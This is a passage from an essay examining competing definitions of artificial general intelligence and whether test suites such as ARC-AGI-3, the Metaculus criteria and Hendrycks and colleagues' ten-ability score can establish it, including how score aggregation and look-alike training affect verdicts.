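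Judged on mathematics alone, the prover belongs with superhuman narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Whether it is also general depends on how much weight one gives the requirement to learn. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills "essential to generality" because developers can't prepare a system in advance for everything people might want from it. This is a strong argument for premise 2 that doesn't depend on any particular benchmark. They add that a system isn't an AGI at a given level if there are "tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot adequately perform". By that rule, failing the games would disqualify the prover.

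A few lines later, however, Morris and colleagues suggest a more lenient rule, under which a system could fail one kind of task and still qualify. They expect the pass mark for an AGI benchmark to be very high but probably below 100%, since people also perform unevenly and still have general intelligence. They leave open whether some tasks, such as learning, should be compulsory. The prover might be a "competent AGI", the level they think best matches what most people mean by AGI, but only if learning isn't compulsory.

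The prover could be an "emerging AGI" either way. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues gave this label to ChatGPT and its rivals, which they rated as no better than emerging at most tasks. Premise 2 therefore needs to specify a level, because a system can qualify for the lowest level and still fail at things most people do easily.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to a generality scale with only two settings, narrow and general. The paper says they proposed five degrees, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. Their scale would suit the prover better, because a system with many abilities and one large gap is neither narrow nor fully general.

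The other criticism, made in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), is that the framework has no fixed procedure for choosing benchmarks or revising the levels, leaving both largely to Google DeepMind, which published the framework and also builds AI systems. Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark because they thought the job was too complex for one group. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which people would keep adding tasks. DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) goes further by listing the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

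### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition concerns what a machine can do, regardless of how it works, and relates directly to the effect on jobs and incomes that makes many people care about AGI. It also suggests a way to measure progress, since people already put a price on work.

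Morris and colleagues object that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. OpenAI could reply that these abilities have indirect economic value, because creative people write books that sell and emotionally intelligent people run companies. Morris and colleagues anticipate this reply but are unsure that economic value covers all of intelligence. They also worry that the wording seems to require people to deploy a system before it counts as AGI, even though laws or ethical concerns might prevent deployment. Reading "outperform" as "could outperform" would solve this problem.

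A deeper difficulty is that the economic value of work changes. Once machines do a kind of work cheaply, its price falls and people move to work that machines do less well. A system could outperform people at most of the work valued in 2018, but not at most of the work people are paid for ten years later. Anyone who uses the definition therefore has to specify which year's jobs count.

The best evidence on whether any system meets the standard is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients paid for, and evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as a human professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

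The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is very fast, but 41.3% is still less than half. The index also counts a tie with the professional as a success, whereas the Charter requires a system to outperform people. And freelance computer work is only part of the economy, which also includes nursing, plumbing and managing a team. A score above 50% would therefore support the claim that AGI had arrived by OpenAI's definition, but it wouldn't prove it.

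GDPval, the OpenAI benchmark missing from Astra's launch, is broader. It covers tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, according to EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI did report 72.6% for Astra on a test of operating a computer. Operating a computer is useful in many jobs, but the score doesn't show that Astra can do most of them.

Astra has nearly the opposite problem from the prover. It solved almost all the unfamiliar games but matched professionals on only about a fifth of the freelance projects. Learning small games quickly is evidently not enough for most paid work. Freelance projects may take days, involve many files and programs, and have to satisfy a client's taste.

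The Charter's definition doesn't directly settle whether the prover is AGI. Proving theorems is only a tiny part of the economy, and nobody earns much by solving puzzle games without instructions, so the games matter only if failing them predicts failure at work. It might, since new employees often have to discover unwritten rules by trying things and seeing how others react. But a company could train a system so thoroughly on common kinds of work that it rarely had to learn anything on the job. If such a system outperformed people at most valuable work and still failed the games, it would be AGI by OpenAI's definition, and premise 2 would be false.

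### People who think AGI has arrived

In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGIs. They regarded generality as the key property. As Morris and colleagues summarise their case, the models could discuss a wide range of topics, perform a wide range of tasks, work in several languages, handle inputs other than text and, in some sense, learn a task from a few examples in a prompt.

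Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but thought that a system also has to be good at what it does. A model that attempts mathematics and often gets it wrong isn't yet general in a useful way. This objection now applies much less to mathematics, but it still applies to the games. A model that can make legal moves in a new game but nearly always loses is general only in the sense that it can take part. That weak sense may be enough for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who would presumably count the prover as AGI as long as it could also talk, write and translate.

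The *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues relies less on breadth alone. Besides olympiad medals and work on new theorems, they cite Jones and Bergen's Turing test, in which GPT-4.5 was judged human 73% of the time, readers who preferred literary texts by language models to those by human experts, and scientific hypotheses that later experiments confirmed. They assume that humans have general intelligence and stress that it varies in kind and degree from person to person. No one person can do everything people can do, so they think it unfair to demand that of a machine.

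They also complain about sceptics who retreat after each success and predict failure at whatever comes next. The ARC benchmarks still use the definition of intelligence that Chollet published in 2019, although the Foundation has released a harder benchmark each time models did well on the last. Changing a test that people can train for is reasonable if the definition stays the same, just as a school sets new exam questions every year, so the complaint does not apply to the benchmarks. It does apply to anyone who cited the low scores in March as proof that AGI was far off, then dismissed the games as trivial after Astra solved them in September.

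Chen and colleagues reject any single decisive test, so failing the games wouldn't by itself disqualify the prover. Its theorems would put it in their highest tier, revolutionary discovery. They would probably accept it as generally intelligent if it also had the ordinary abilities of a language model, such as conversation. Their argument wouldn't apply to a prover that could only prove theorems, because, according to *Turing cycles*, it rests partly on the fact that the best systems aren't limited to one kind of task.

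Chen and colleagues' case is strongest against a very demanding standard, such as matching the best human at everything. It is weaker against premise 2, which requires only something that nearly everyone can do. People differ greatly, but hardly any healthy adult would fail all 135 simple games after an honest attempt. The claim that intelligence varies in kind would cover the prover only if a general intelligence could lack this ability altogether and make up for it with others. Chen and colleagues don't set a limit on how much compensation is reasonable.

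### People who doubt that the idea makes sense

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun rejects the term AGI because, as OODA Loop quotes him, "human intelligence is nowhere near general". He prefers the term "human-level AI", which he says would need reasoning, planning, persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world. He thinks current systems lack all four.

The ARC games can illustrate his point. If a fixed rule scrambled the positions of all 4,096 cells, so that neighbouring cells ended up far apart, the game would have the same rules, but people would see only coloured noise and fail. A program that treats the cells as an unordered collection of numbers would play no worse than before. People are good at the original games partly because the designers chose games that suit human expectations about objects and space.

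Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in what it learns. But he argued that brains are still extremely general, because their basic design could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks the same is true of the large models behind today's AI.

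Hassabis is right that a system can be general without being equally good at everything, but his criterion is too weak to be very useful. With unlimited time and data, even a very slow learner could master a new game that people learn in a few minutes. The prover's design might well be able to learn the games in principle. Hassabis himself seems to want more from AGI, since Fortune (2026) reports that in January he called the systems of the time "nowhere near" it. By May he thought AGI possible within five years, The Decoder reported.

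If LeCun is right that nothing has general intelligence, premise 2 is trivially true. Systems that fail the games lack general intelligence, but so does every system that passes them, and so does every person. The premise is useful only if we replace "general intelligence" with "human-level AI". The prover would then probably fail LeCun's standard, because unfamiliar games require planning and memory, two of the four abilities he lists.

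Some researchers also doubt that there is a single thing to measure. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (*Science*, 2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote that researchers in the early 2000s adopted the term AGI to revive the field's original ambition of reproducing intelligence as a whole. She argued that AI researchers have tended to think of intelligence as an agent's ability to pursue goals, almost regardless of its body or surroundings. Many people who study humans and animals think of it as a mixture of general and specialised abilities that suits a creature's particular way of life. On the second view, we shouldn't expect to be able to place a theorem prover, a person and an octopus on one scale.

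*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many rival definitions of AGI and opposes using it as a goal. One account in its table, by Attard-Frost, treats intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance" that agents, their environments and the people who measure them construct together. If so, whether the games matter depends partly on what the people asking want a machine for. That is plausible for choosing a product, but less helpful for predicting what a machine will do in situations nobody planned for, since the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values.

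OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has moved away from treating AGI as a sharp threshold. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes him as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time".

### What the definitions disagree about

Most of the conflict over the prover is about whether to judge intelligence by what a system can already do or by what it can learn. OpenAI's standard uses the first and Chollet's the second. Morris and colleagues want both because a system that can't learn will eventually meet a task its developers didn't prepare it for, which is the best defence of premise 2.

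This defence doesn't quite cover the games. A system could fail to learn by trial and error and still learn very well from books, examples or a teacher. The prover probably has to learn new definitions and methods to do research mathematics. Premise 2 would be much easier to defend if it were about systems that can't learn unfamiliar tasks by any means that ordinary people use. As it stands, it requires learning by trial and error, and its defenders need to explain why that is indispensable. They could say that real situations rarely come with instructions, so an agent that needs them will often be helpless. This is persuasive for a robot or an independent worker, but less so for a system that always has people around to explain things.

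The definitions also compare machines with different people. Morris and colleagues use percentiles of skilled adults, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes the ten-ability score, uses a well-educated adult. Another definition in the collection mentioned above requires a machine to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. ARC Prize tested ordinary members of the public. The choice hardly matters for mathematics, because the prover surpasses everyone. But a newly invented game has no experts yet, so the machine can only be compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time.

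With its reasoning retained, GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat worse than the average tester on the public games. But many individual testers must have done worse than it did, and nobody would deny that those testers have general intelligence.

Breadth and depth can conflict in a similar way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would accept many abilities at a modest level, whereas the prover has one ability at an extraordinary level. None of the five main definitions lets depth in a single field make up for a lack of breadth, so a machine that could only prove theorems, even at a superhuman level, would not be AGI under any of them, whether or not premise 2 is true. The prover is a difficult case only if it also has the other abilities of a modern language model.

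Finally, a verdict may apply to a model alone or to the system around it. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time with instructions to pose as a slang-using young person and 36% without them. Morris and colleagues judged that the image generator DALL-E 2 was expert in theory but perhaps only competent in practice, because most people couldn't write prompts that got its best results. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent is whatever turns the complete history into the next action. A model whose harness discards part of the history is therefore a different agent from the same model with a full record, and may have a different level of intelligence.

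Chollet's formula counts anything a programmer builds into a harness as prior knowledge and gives the system less credit for its success. A general memory and the Foundation's replay program can both produce a score near 100%, but only the general memory leaves the system with something to learn.

The table assumes that the prover also has the ordinary abilities of a language model.

| Definition or position | Standard | Is the prover generally intelligent? | Is premise 2 true? |
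|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | An interrogator can't tell it from a person | Yes in a short chat, no if the interrogator invents games | Only for a demanding version |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | A matter of degree, with no pass mark | Not clearly |
| Chollet | Efficiency at acquiring skills | Less than a person; not AGI by ARC Prize's standard | Yes, with ARC Prize's standard |
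| Morris and colleagues | Performance on most cognitive tasks, including learning | "Emerging" yes; "competent" no, if learning is compulsory | Depends on the level |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforms people at most valuable work | Unknown without evidence about work | Not necessarily |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | A wide range of abilities | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | The overall weight of evidence | Probably yes | No |
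| LeCun | Nothing is truly general; aim for human level | No, and neither is a person | Yes, but trivially |

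## Defining AGI by a test suite

Some people define AGI by naming the tests a machine has to pass. By premise 3, whether a system counts as AGI then depends on which tests they choose and how they combine the scores. The first section showed this with an invented suite of two benchmarks. Real suites have the same dependence, though it does more harm in some cases than in others.

No test suite for AGI is generally accepted. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference on AGI, compared GPT-6 Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since Turing's day. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the society found that none of these tests was generally accepted. It also noted that neither Huang nor OpenAI's Greg Brockman had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

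### Evidence and definition

A pregnancy test gives very good evidence of pregnancy, but nobody defines pregnancy as a positive result. If we did, false positives would be impossible by definition, so doctors could not find faults in the test and manufacturers could not improve its accuracy.

Likewise, if AGI is defined as passing a test suite, any system that passes is an AGI, even if it passed by a trick. People who examine the system and find the trick can discount the result only if passing is treated as evidence of AGI rather than its definition.

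A test is necessary for AGI if every AGI would pass it, and sufficient if only an AGI would pass it. Adding two three-digit numbers is presumably necessary but not sufficient, since a pocket calculator can do it. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is clearly not necessary, since nobody managed it for more than 160 years, and premises 1 and 2 together imply that it isn't sufficient either.

Passing the suite has to be both necessary and sufficient for a system to count as AGI, which makes the suite hard to design. Each extra test makes it harder for a narrow system to pass, but also risks excluding a system that ought to count.

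### Passing every test

The best-known suite with an all-or-nothing rule is a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four requirements:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award from a chatbot competition.
- Get at least 90% of a set of Winograd sentences right.
- Reach the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The system has to work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
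- Learn Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s, from the picture on the screen, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A Winograd sentence contains a pronoun that a reader can interpret only by knowing something about the world. In "The hammer broke the mirror because it was fragile", "it" means the mirror. If "heavy" replaces "fragile", "it" means the hammer.

One system has to do all four things. It must also be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress in the game. This rule is meant to stop developers from combining four separate programs.

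The Metaculus question was still open in the second half of 2026, and about 1,800 people had made forecasts by then. Their median date was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029.

Critics complain that Metaculus forecasters are predicting when four specific criteria will be met, and that others then report the result as a forecast of AGI. The Decoder's 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* is an example, since the question was about an exam, some sentences, a conversation and an Atari game. The median forecast was then January 2026, about 25 years earlier than forecasters had expected in early 2020. No system had met the criteria by the end of January 2026.

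By most accounts, the game was the only test left to pass. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises a February post by Ethan Mollick, who credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* also names the game as the only obstacle. But Mollick credited three different models, and the question requires a single one. Combining their results matters little here, because a newer model could very probably pass all three tests. Confusing one model with another matters more with Astra. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, since a stronger, unreleased model found it.

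Even these fairly precise criteria leave room for argument. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the required conversation as two hours long, but GPT-4.5 fooled people in five-minute chats. Only the developers know how many SAT exams are in a model's training data, and they have little reason to disclose it. An interrogator could also identify most commercial models by asking for something their makers forbid, but the refusal would reflect company policy rather than intelligence.

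A system could pass all four tests without being general. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical version of GPT-5 with extra training on SAT questions, Winograd sentences and Montezuma's Revenge. This version would be a single network with no separate part for the game, so it would satisfy the rule against combining separate programs. But it might be no better at other tasks, or even worse, because extra training on one task often harms performance on others.

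The question's requirements may not be necessary for general intelligence either. The question describes them as easy for a typical college-educated person, but one is a 75th-percentile exam score, and three-quarters of students fall below that by definition. College graduates do better than average on such exams, but it isn't obvious that a typical one would easily reach that score. And a blind person, though generally intelligent, can't read images of exam pages or play an Atari game by sight.

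Requiring a system to pass every test also compounds small chances of failure. A system that independently has a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all the tests in a suite of four 66% of the time, and in a suite of ten 35% of the time. Human testers finished 42% of the ARC-AGI-3 games they tried on the public set, so a rule that required finishing every game would exclude almost everyone.

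The prover, the imaginary machine from the last section that proves new theorems but can't learn simple games, would fail this suite because it includes Montezuma's Revenge. If Anthony had chosen another written exam instead of a game, the prover would pass. So premise 3 is true of this suite, and the choice of a single test decides the kind of case in dispute.

### Averaging ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides human cognition into ten abilities and weights each at 10%. The overall score is an average, so a system gets credit for partial progress. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a hierarchy that psychologists built from a century of human test results. Many of the test tasks are simple for people, such as recalling a story or finding a shape in a crowded picture.

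| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, gives GPT-5's total as 58%, the figure that people often quote.

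GPT-5 already received full marks for mathematics in 2025 because the questions stop at calculus. A system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same ten points. Christian Szegedy, one of the framework's co-authors, had argued five years earlier that the best way to general intelligence was to build a superhuman mathematician first, but the framework gives mathematics only a tenth of the total score.

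The item closest to ARC-AGI-3 is "adaptation", the ability to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on one's guesses. It is worth one point in a hundred by the weights Fourati lists. A machine that matched humans in every other respect but couldn't learn by trial and error might score 99%. Anyone who thinks this ability is essential to generality will find the weighting strange.

*A Definition of AGI* reserves the name AGI for a score of 100%. A system can average 100% only by getting full marks on every part, so the definition is another all-or-nothing suite. The rule for combining scores affects only the measure of how far a system still has to go.

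### How much a weakness should cost

Suppose a system scores 100 on eight of ten abilities and 0 on the other two, vision and hearing. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 800 / 10 = 80. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, is 0 because two of the scores are 0.

A mediocre system that scores 40 on everything has an arithmetic mean and a geometric mean of 40. The first system is far ahead of it by arithmetic mean but behind it by geometric mean. We can't tell from the ten scores alone which system is closer to AGI.

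Fourati argues that the ordinary average is misleading because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. In a person, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on lasting memories, so a complete failure in one ability should hold back the others. His solution starts from a formula with an adjustable exponent, p:

```
AGI_p = ( (s1^p + s2^p + ... + sn^p) / n )^(1/p)
```

Here s1 to sn are the scores on n abilities. With p = 1, AGI_p is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven scores even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the system's lowest score. To avoid picking one value of p, Fourati averages AGI_p over the range from p = −1 to p = 1 to get his coherence-based score.

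| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its true geometric mean is zero, not 16%. Fourati gets 16% by replacing zeros with one in a million, so that a single zero doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. This constant has no psychological meaning, but it visibly affects the score. It gives 16% if full marks count as 1, but about 10% if they count as 100, as they do in the printed formula.

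The formula does show what is holding a system back. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that improves only in long-term memory storage, where its score rises from 0 to 30. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 58 to 61, while its geometric mean would jump to about 55. If memory is the bottleneck, the geometric mean better reflects the value of the improvement.

But not every zero is a bottleneck. By the same formula, the system with perfect scores on everything except vision and hearing gets about 28%, hardly more than GPT-5. Helen Keller could neither see nor hear, yet she had no trouble with reasoning, memory or language, so treating a missing sense like a missing memory gives an absurd result in her case. The framework is even harder on such a person than the example suggests, because eight of the ten points for working memory involve pictures, sound or both.

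A strict mean is also sensitive to how finely the abilities are divided. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to the parts of each ability, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19%, and its scores for vision and hearing drop almost to zero. He concludes that even 24% is too high. One could equally conclude that the method is too strict, since it would give every person a zero if human abilities were divided finely enough.

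The ordinary average has a milder version of this problem. The ten abilities include three kinds of memory. If Hendrycks and his colleagues had counted memory as one ability, GPT-5's score would have been about 65% instead of 57%, with no change in what the model could do.

Fourati supports the coherence-based score of 24% by noting that it is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, while 58% is much further away. This is weak support, because two percentages on unrelated scales can agree by chance. GPT-5.6's official scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 were later more than 80 points apart, so no single measure of coherence could match both. Fourati accepts that any such score depends on the suite behind it and that the suite has to cover all the essential abilities, which is very nearly premise 3.

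### What a test measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. It isn't obvious that a set of questions measures intelligence, so psychologists check whether the scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability and whether they predict what people do outside the test.

Those checks don't carry over to machines. The mathematics section of the SAT reveals something about a student partly because students have limited time and memory, and can't prepare by reading every exam ever printed, as a language model can. Anthony saw this problem, and the limit of ten SAT exams is an attempt to restore the test's validity. Montezuma's Revenge has a similar weakness as a test of learning something new, since people have been writing guides to it for decades.

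*A Definition of AGI* tries to deal with this by testing narrow abilities directly, because a system may solve a general task by a "compensatory" strategy, as when a model with no lasting memory rereads a long record of the conversation. But two tests of the same narrow ability can also give conflicting results. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, while Haznitrama and colleagues found that several models came within the human range on a card-sorting test of this kind, so at least one of these tests must be measuring something besides adaptation.

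A test can also become less valid over time. The British economist Charles Goodhart warned in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. People now use Goodhart's law more broadly, to mean that a measure gets worse once somebody has a reason to target it. AI companies have strong reasons to improve their scores on famous benchmarks, and the easiest way is to train on similar tasks.

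The *ARC-AGI-3* paper distinguishes look-alike training, in which a developer trains a system on imitations of the public games, from task-specific overfitting, in which the developer prepares it for the very games it will play. Keeping the test games secret prevents overfitting of this kind but does little against look-alike training, because the developer needs only a few public examples to imitate. The paper therefore calls for private tests that differ in kind from anything the public has seen.

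A short calculation shows how much damage look-alike training can do. Suppose that, before a test, someone thinks a system has a 10% chance of being an AGI. An AGI would pass 95% of the time and any other system 5% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is an AGI rises to

```
(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.140 ≈ 68%
```

If developers train on imitations and 60% of the systems that aren't AGIs pass, a pass raises the chance that a system is an AGI from 10% to only 0.095 / 0.635, or about 15%. A failure is still very informative, because it lowers the chance from 10% to about 1.4%, compared with about 0.6% before the training. Lukas Donkers, the game developer quoted in the first section, could therefore trust low scores on ARC-AGI-3 and distrust a perfect one without contradicting himself.

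All of this assumes that passing the suite is evidence of AGI. If passing is instead the definition of AGI, a system that passes by training on imitations of the tests is an AGI, and Goodhart's law no longer applies because the score isn't a proxy for anything else. This seems to me the most serious objection to defining AGI by a suite, more serious than any disagreement over how to weight the tests.

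### A target that moves

The ARC Prize Foundation responds to look-alike training by repeatedly replacing the test. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, which the paper calls "definitionally a moving target". The designers look for something that ordinary people can do and leading systems can't, build a benchmark around it, and repeat the process when systems catch up.

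Under this approach, no particular test suite defines AGI. The Foundation's definition, based on acquiring skills as people do, stays the same, and each benchmark is an attempt to find a counterexample to the claim that a machine meets it. The approach also implies a distant endpoint. A machine would be an AGI when nobody, however hard they tried, could devise a task that ordinary people learn easily and the machine doesn't.

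After Astra scored 99.9%, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that it "clears this bar" and called the result a step change in what leading models can do. The Foundation refused to call Astra an AGI, which was consistent with its warning at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. For its next benchmarks, it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including its own successors.

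In April, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper had already described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as being well outside our reach. But improving an AI system and producing a major innovation both fit awkwardly with the idea of a residual gap between machines and people in general. Members of the public could solve the games at a test centre, but very few of them could do either of these things in 90 minutes, or even in a year. If the next benchmark has no baseline of ordinary people, a low score won't reveal such a gap and may only show that machines are not yet as good as the best research teams.

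### The goalposts dispute

Accusations of moving the goalposts became common after Astra's launch. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the research firm Forrester then accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. It pointed out that he had helped write *A Definition of AGI* but now judged Astra by ten tasks from a bet, several of which it said looked more like superintelligence.

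The bet was with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. AGI Society explains that the two men agreed on ten very different tasks and would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Both of Marcus's standards were therefore already public in September, but he chose between them after the result was known, and he chose the one that Astra was less likely to meet. That is a smaller fault than inventing a new standard, but it makes his verdict less informative. He could avoid this by saying in advance which standard takes priority.

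The eight-out-of-ten rule is another way of combining scores, between averaging them and requiring a perfect result. It lets a system fail any two tasks completely. If one of the ten tasks were learning an unfamiliar game, the prover could still pass the suite without being able to do it.

Sometimes there is a good reason to change a test. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) traces the habit of changing tests to the beginnings of the field. The proposal for the 1956 workshop that named artificial intelligence didn't define intelligence, so researchers judged progress by particular capabilities, such as reasoning or using language. What counted as intelligence then shifted as machines succeeded. This could be seen as cheating, but it could also be seen as learning. People once supposed that only a generally intelligent machine could play superb chess. When a narrow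 program did it, they learned they had been wrong, and it would have been foolish to keep using chess as the test.

If learning of this kind never ends, no result can count in a machine's favour. This criticism applies, in a mild form, to the ARC Prize Foundation. In March it used low scores as the "receipt" for the claim that AGI did not exist, but in September it did not treat high scores as a receipt for the opposite. Its position is consistent if doing well at the games is necessary but not sufficient for AGI. It would be more persuasive if the Foundation also said what result would satisfy it, for instance how long outsiders would have to search for a remaining gap before it accepted that there was none.

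### The case for a written suite

A written test suite has advantages over a loose description. It is public, so anyone can apply it without asking its designers, and it is dated, so nobody can quietly change it after seeing a result. Forecasts based on it can also be proved wrong. In 2023, the median forecast for a system that would pass the suite was January 2026, and in February anyone could see that no such system had arrived. Huang's claim that "AGI has arrived" can't be checked in the same way.

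Loose definitions don't settle arguments either. At the start of 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, described a dispute over whether Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI. The writer Dean Ball had suggested that it at least met the definition in OpenAI's Charter. The newsletter disagreed. Both sides had access to the same model and definition, but the definition didn't specify what to measure. The newsletter concluded that people should set out clearer milestones.

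A defender of suites can also accept that the choice of suite is partly arbitrary. People mature gradually, but many countries treat them as adults from the age of 18 because courts need a rule that everyone can apply, and 18 is near enough. Two people making a bet, or a government that wants a law to take effect at a certain level of AI, may reasonably settle for a suite on the same grounds.

This is a good defence of suites as milestones, because it justifies a line by its usefulness for a purpose, which is the sort of outside reason that premise 3 requires. But the name "AGI" becomes misleading when people use it without that purpose in mind. A court doesn't infer that a particular 18-year-old is wise, but readers of a forecast about four tests may well infer that a machine able to do nearly anything is due next year. Calling the milestone "the 2020 Metaculus criteria" would prevent that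 mistake and lose very little.

Hendrycks and his colleagues have a different defence, which also comes from outside the suite. They took their ten abilities from an established theory of human cognition. The theory is a better reason for including memory and reasoning than for weighting all ten abilities equally, which they did to give priority to breadth. The defence also works only if the abilities that distinguish one person from another are the right ones to look for in a machine.

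Premise 3 matters most for systems that pass some tests and fail others, such as GPT-5 or the prover, and these are the ones people argue about. If a machine passes every proposed test or fails them all, the choice of suite doesn't change whether it counts as an AGI.

### Whether any finite suite can establish generality

For any fixed list of tests with known answers, somebody could write a program that stores the answers and can do nothing else. The Foundation's replay program is such a program for the 25 public games. So passing a fixed, public suite can't guarantee that a program is general, however long the suite is.

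Secret tests prevent this trick and let us estimate an upper limit on a system's failure rate. Suppose a system would fail a fraction f of the games that a studio produces. If 55 of those games are chosen at random, the chance that it solves them all is (1 − f)^55, which is only 5% when f is 5.3%. A perfect run on 55 secret games is therefore decent evidence that the system would fail fewer than about one in 19 of the studio's games. With 1,000 games, the figure would be about one in 330.

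The words "from the same source" limit this conclusion. AGI in the Foundation's sense covers every skill a human can acquire, and nobody has a list of those skills from which to draw a random sample. Testing a system on more games would give a more precise estimate of how well it plays such games, but would not show how well it would do as a nurse's assistant or a detective.

An hour-long test can reveal a fair amount about how a student will cope with a subject they have never studied. Such tests work because psychologists have compared many people's scores with what those people did later, and because a new student is built much like the earlier ones. But each new AI model may differ from the last in its training, size and harness, and companies rarely say how.

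A finite test suite can support a claim of generality only when combined with knowledge of the system. If the developer published an account of the training data, outsiders could check how far the tests went beyond it. A company could also freeze a model and then invite people who had never worked on AI benchmarks to invent tests for it, so that the model couldn't have been trained for those tests. Those people would still have to decide what was worth testing, and nurses would probably choose very different tests than mathematicians would.
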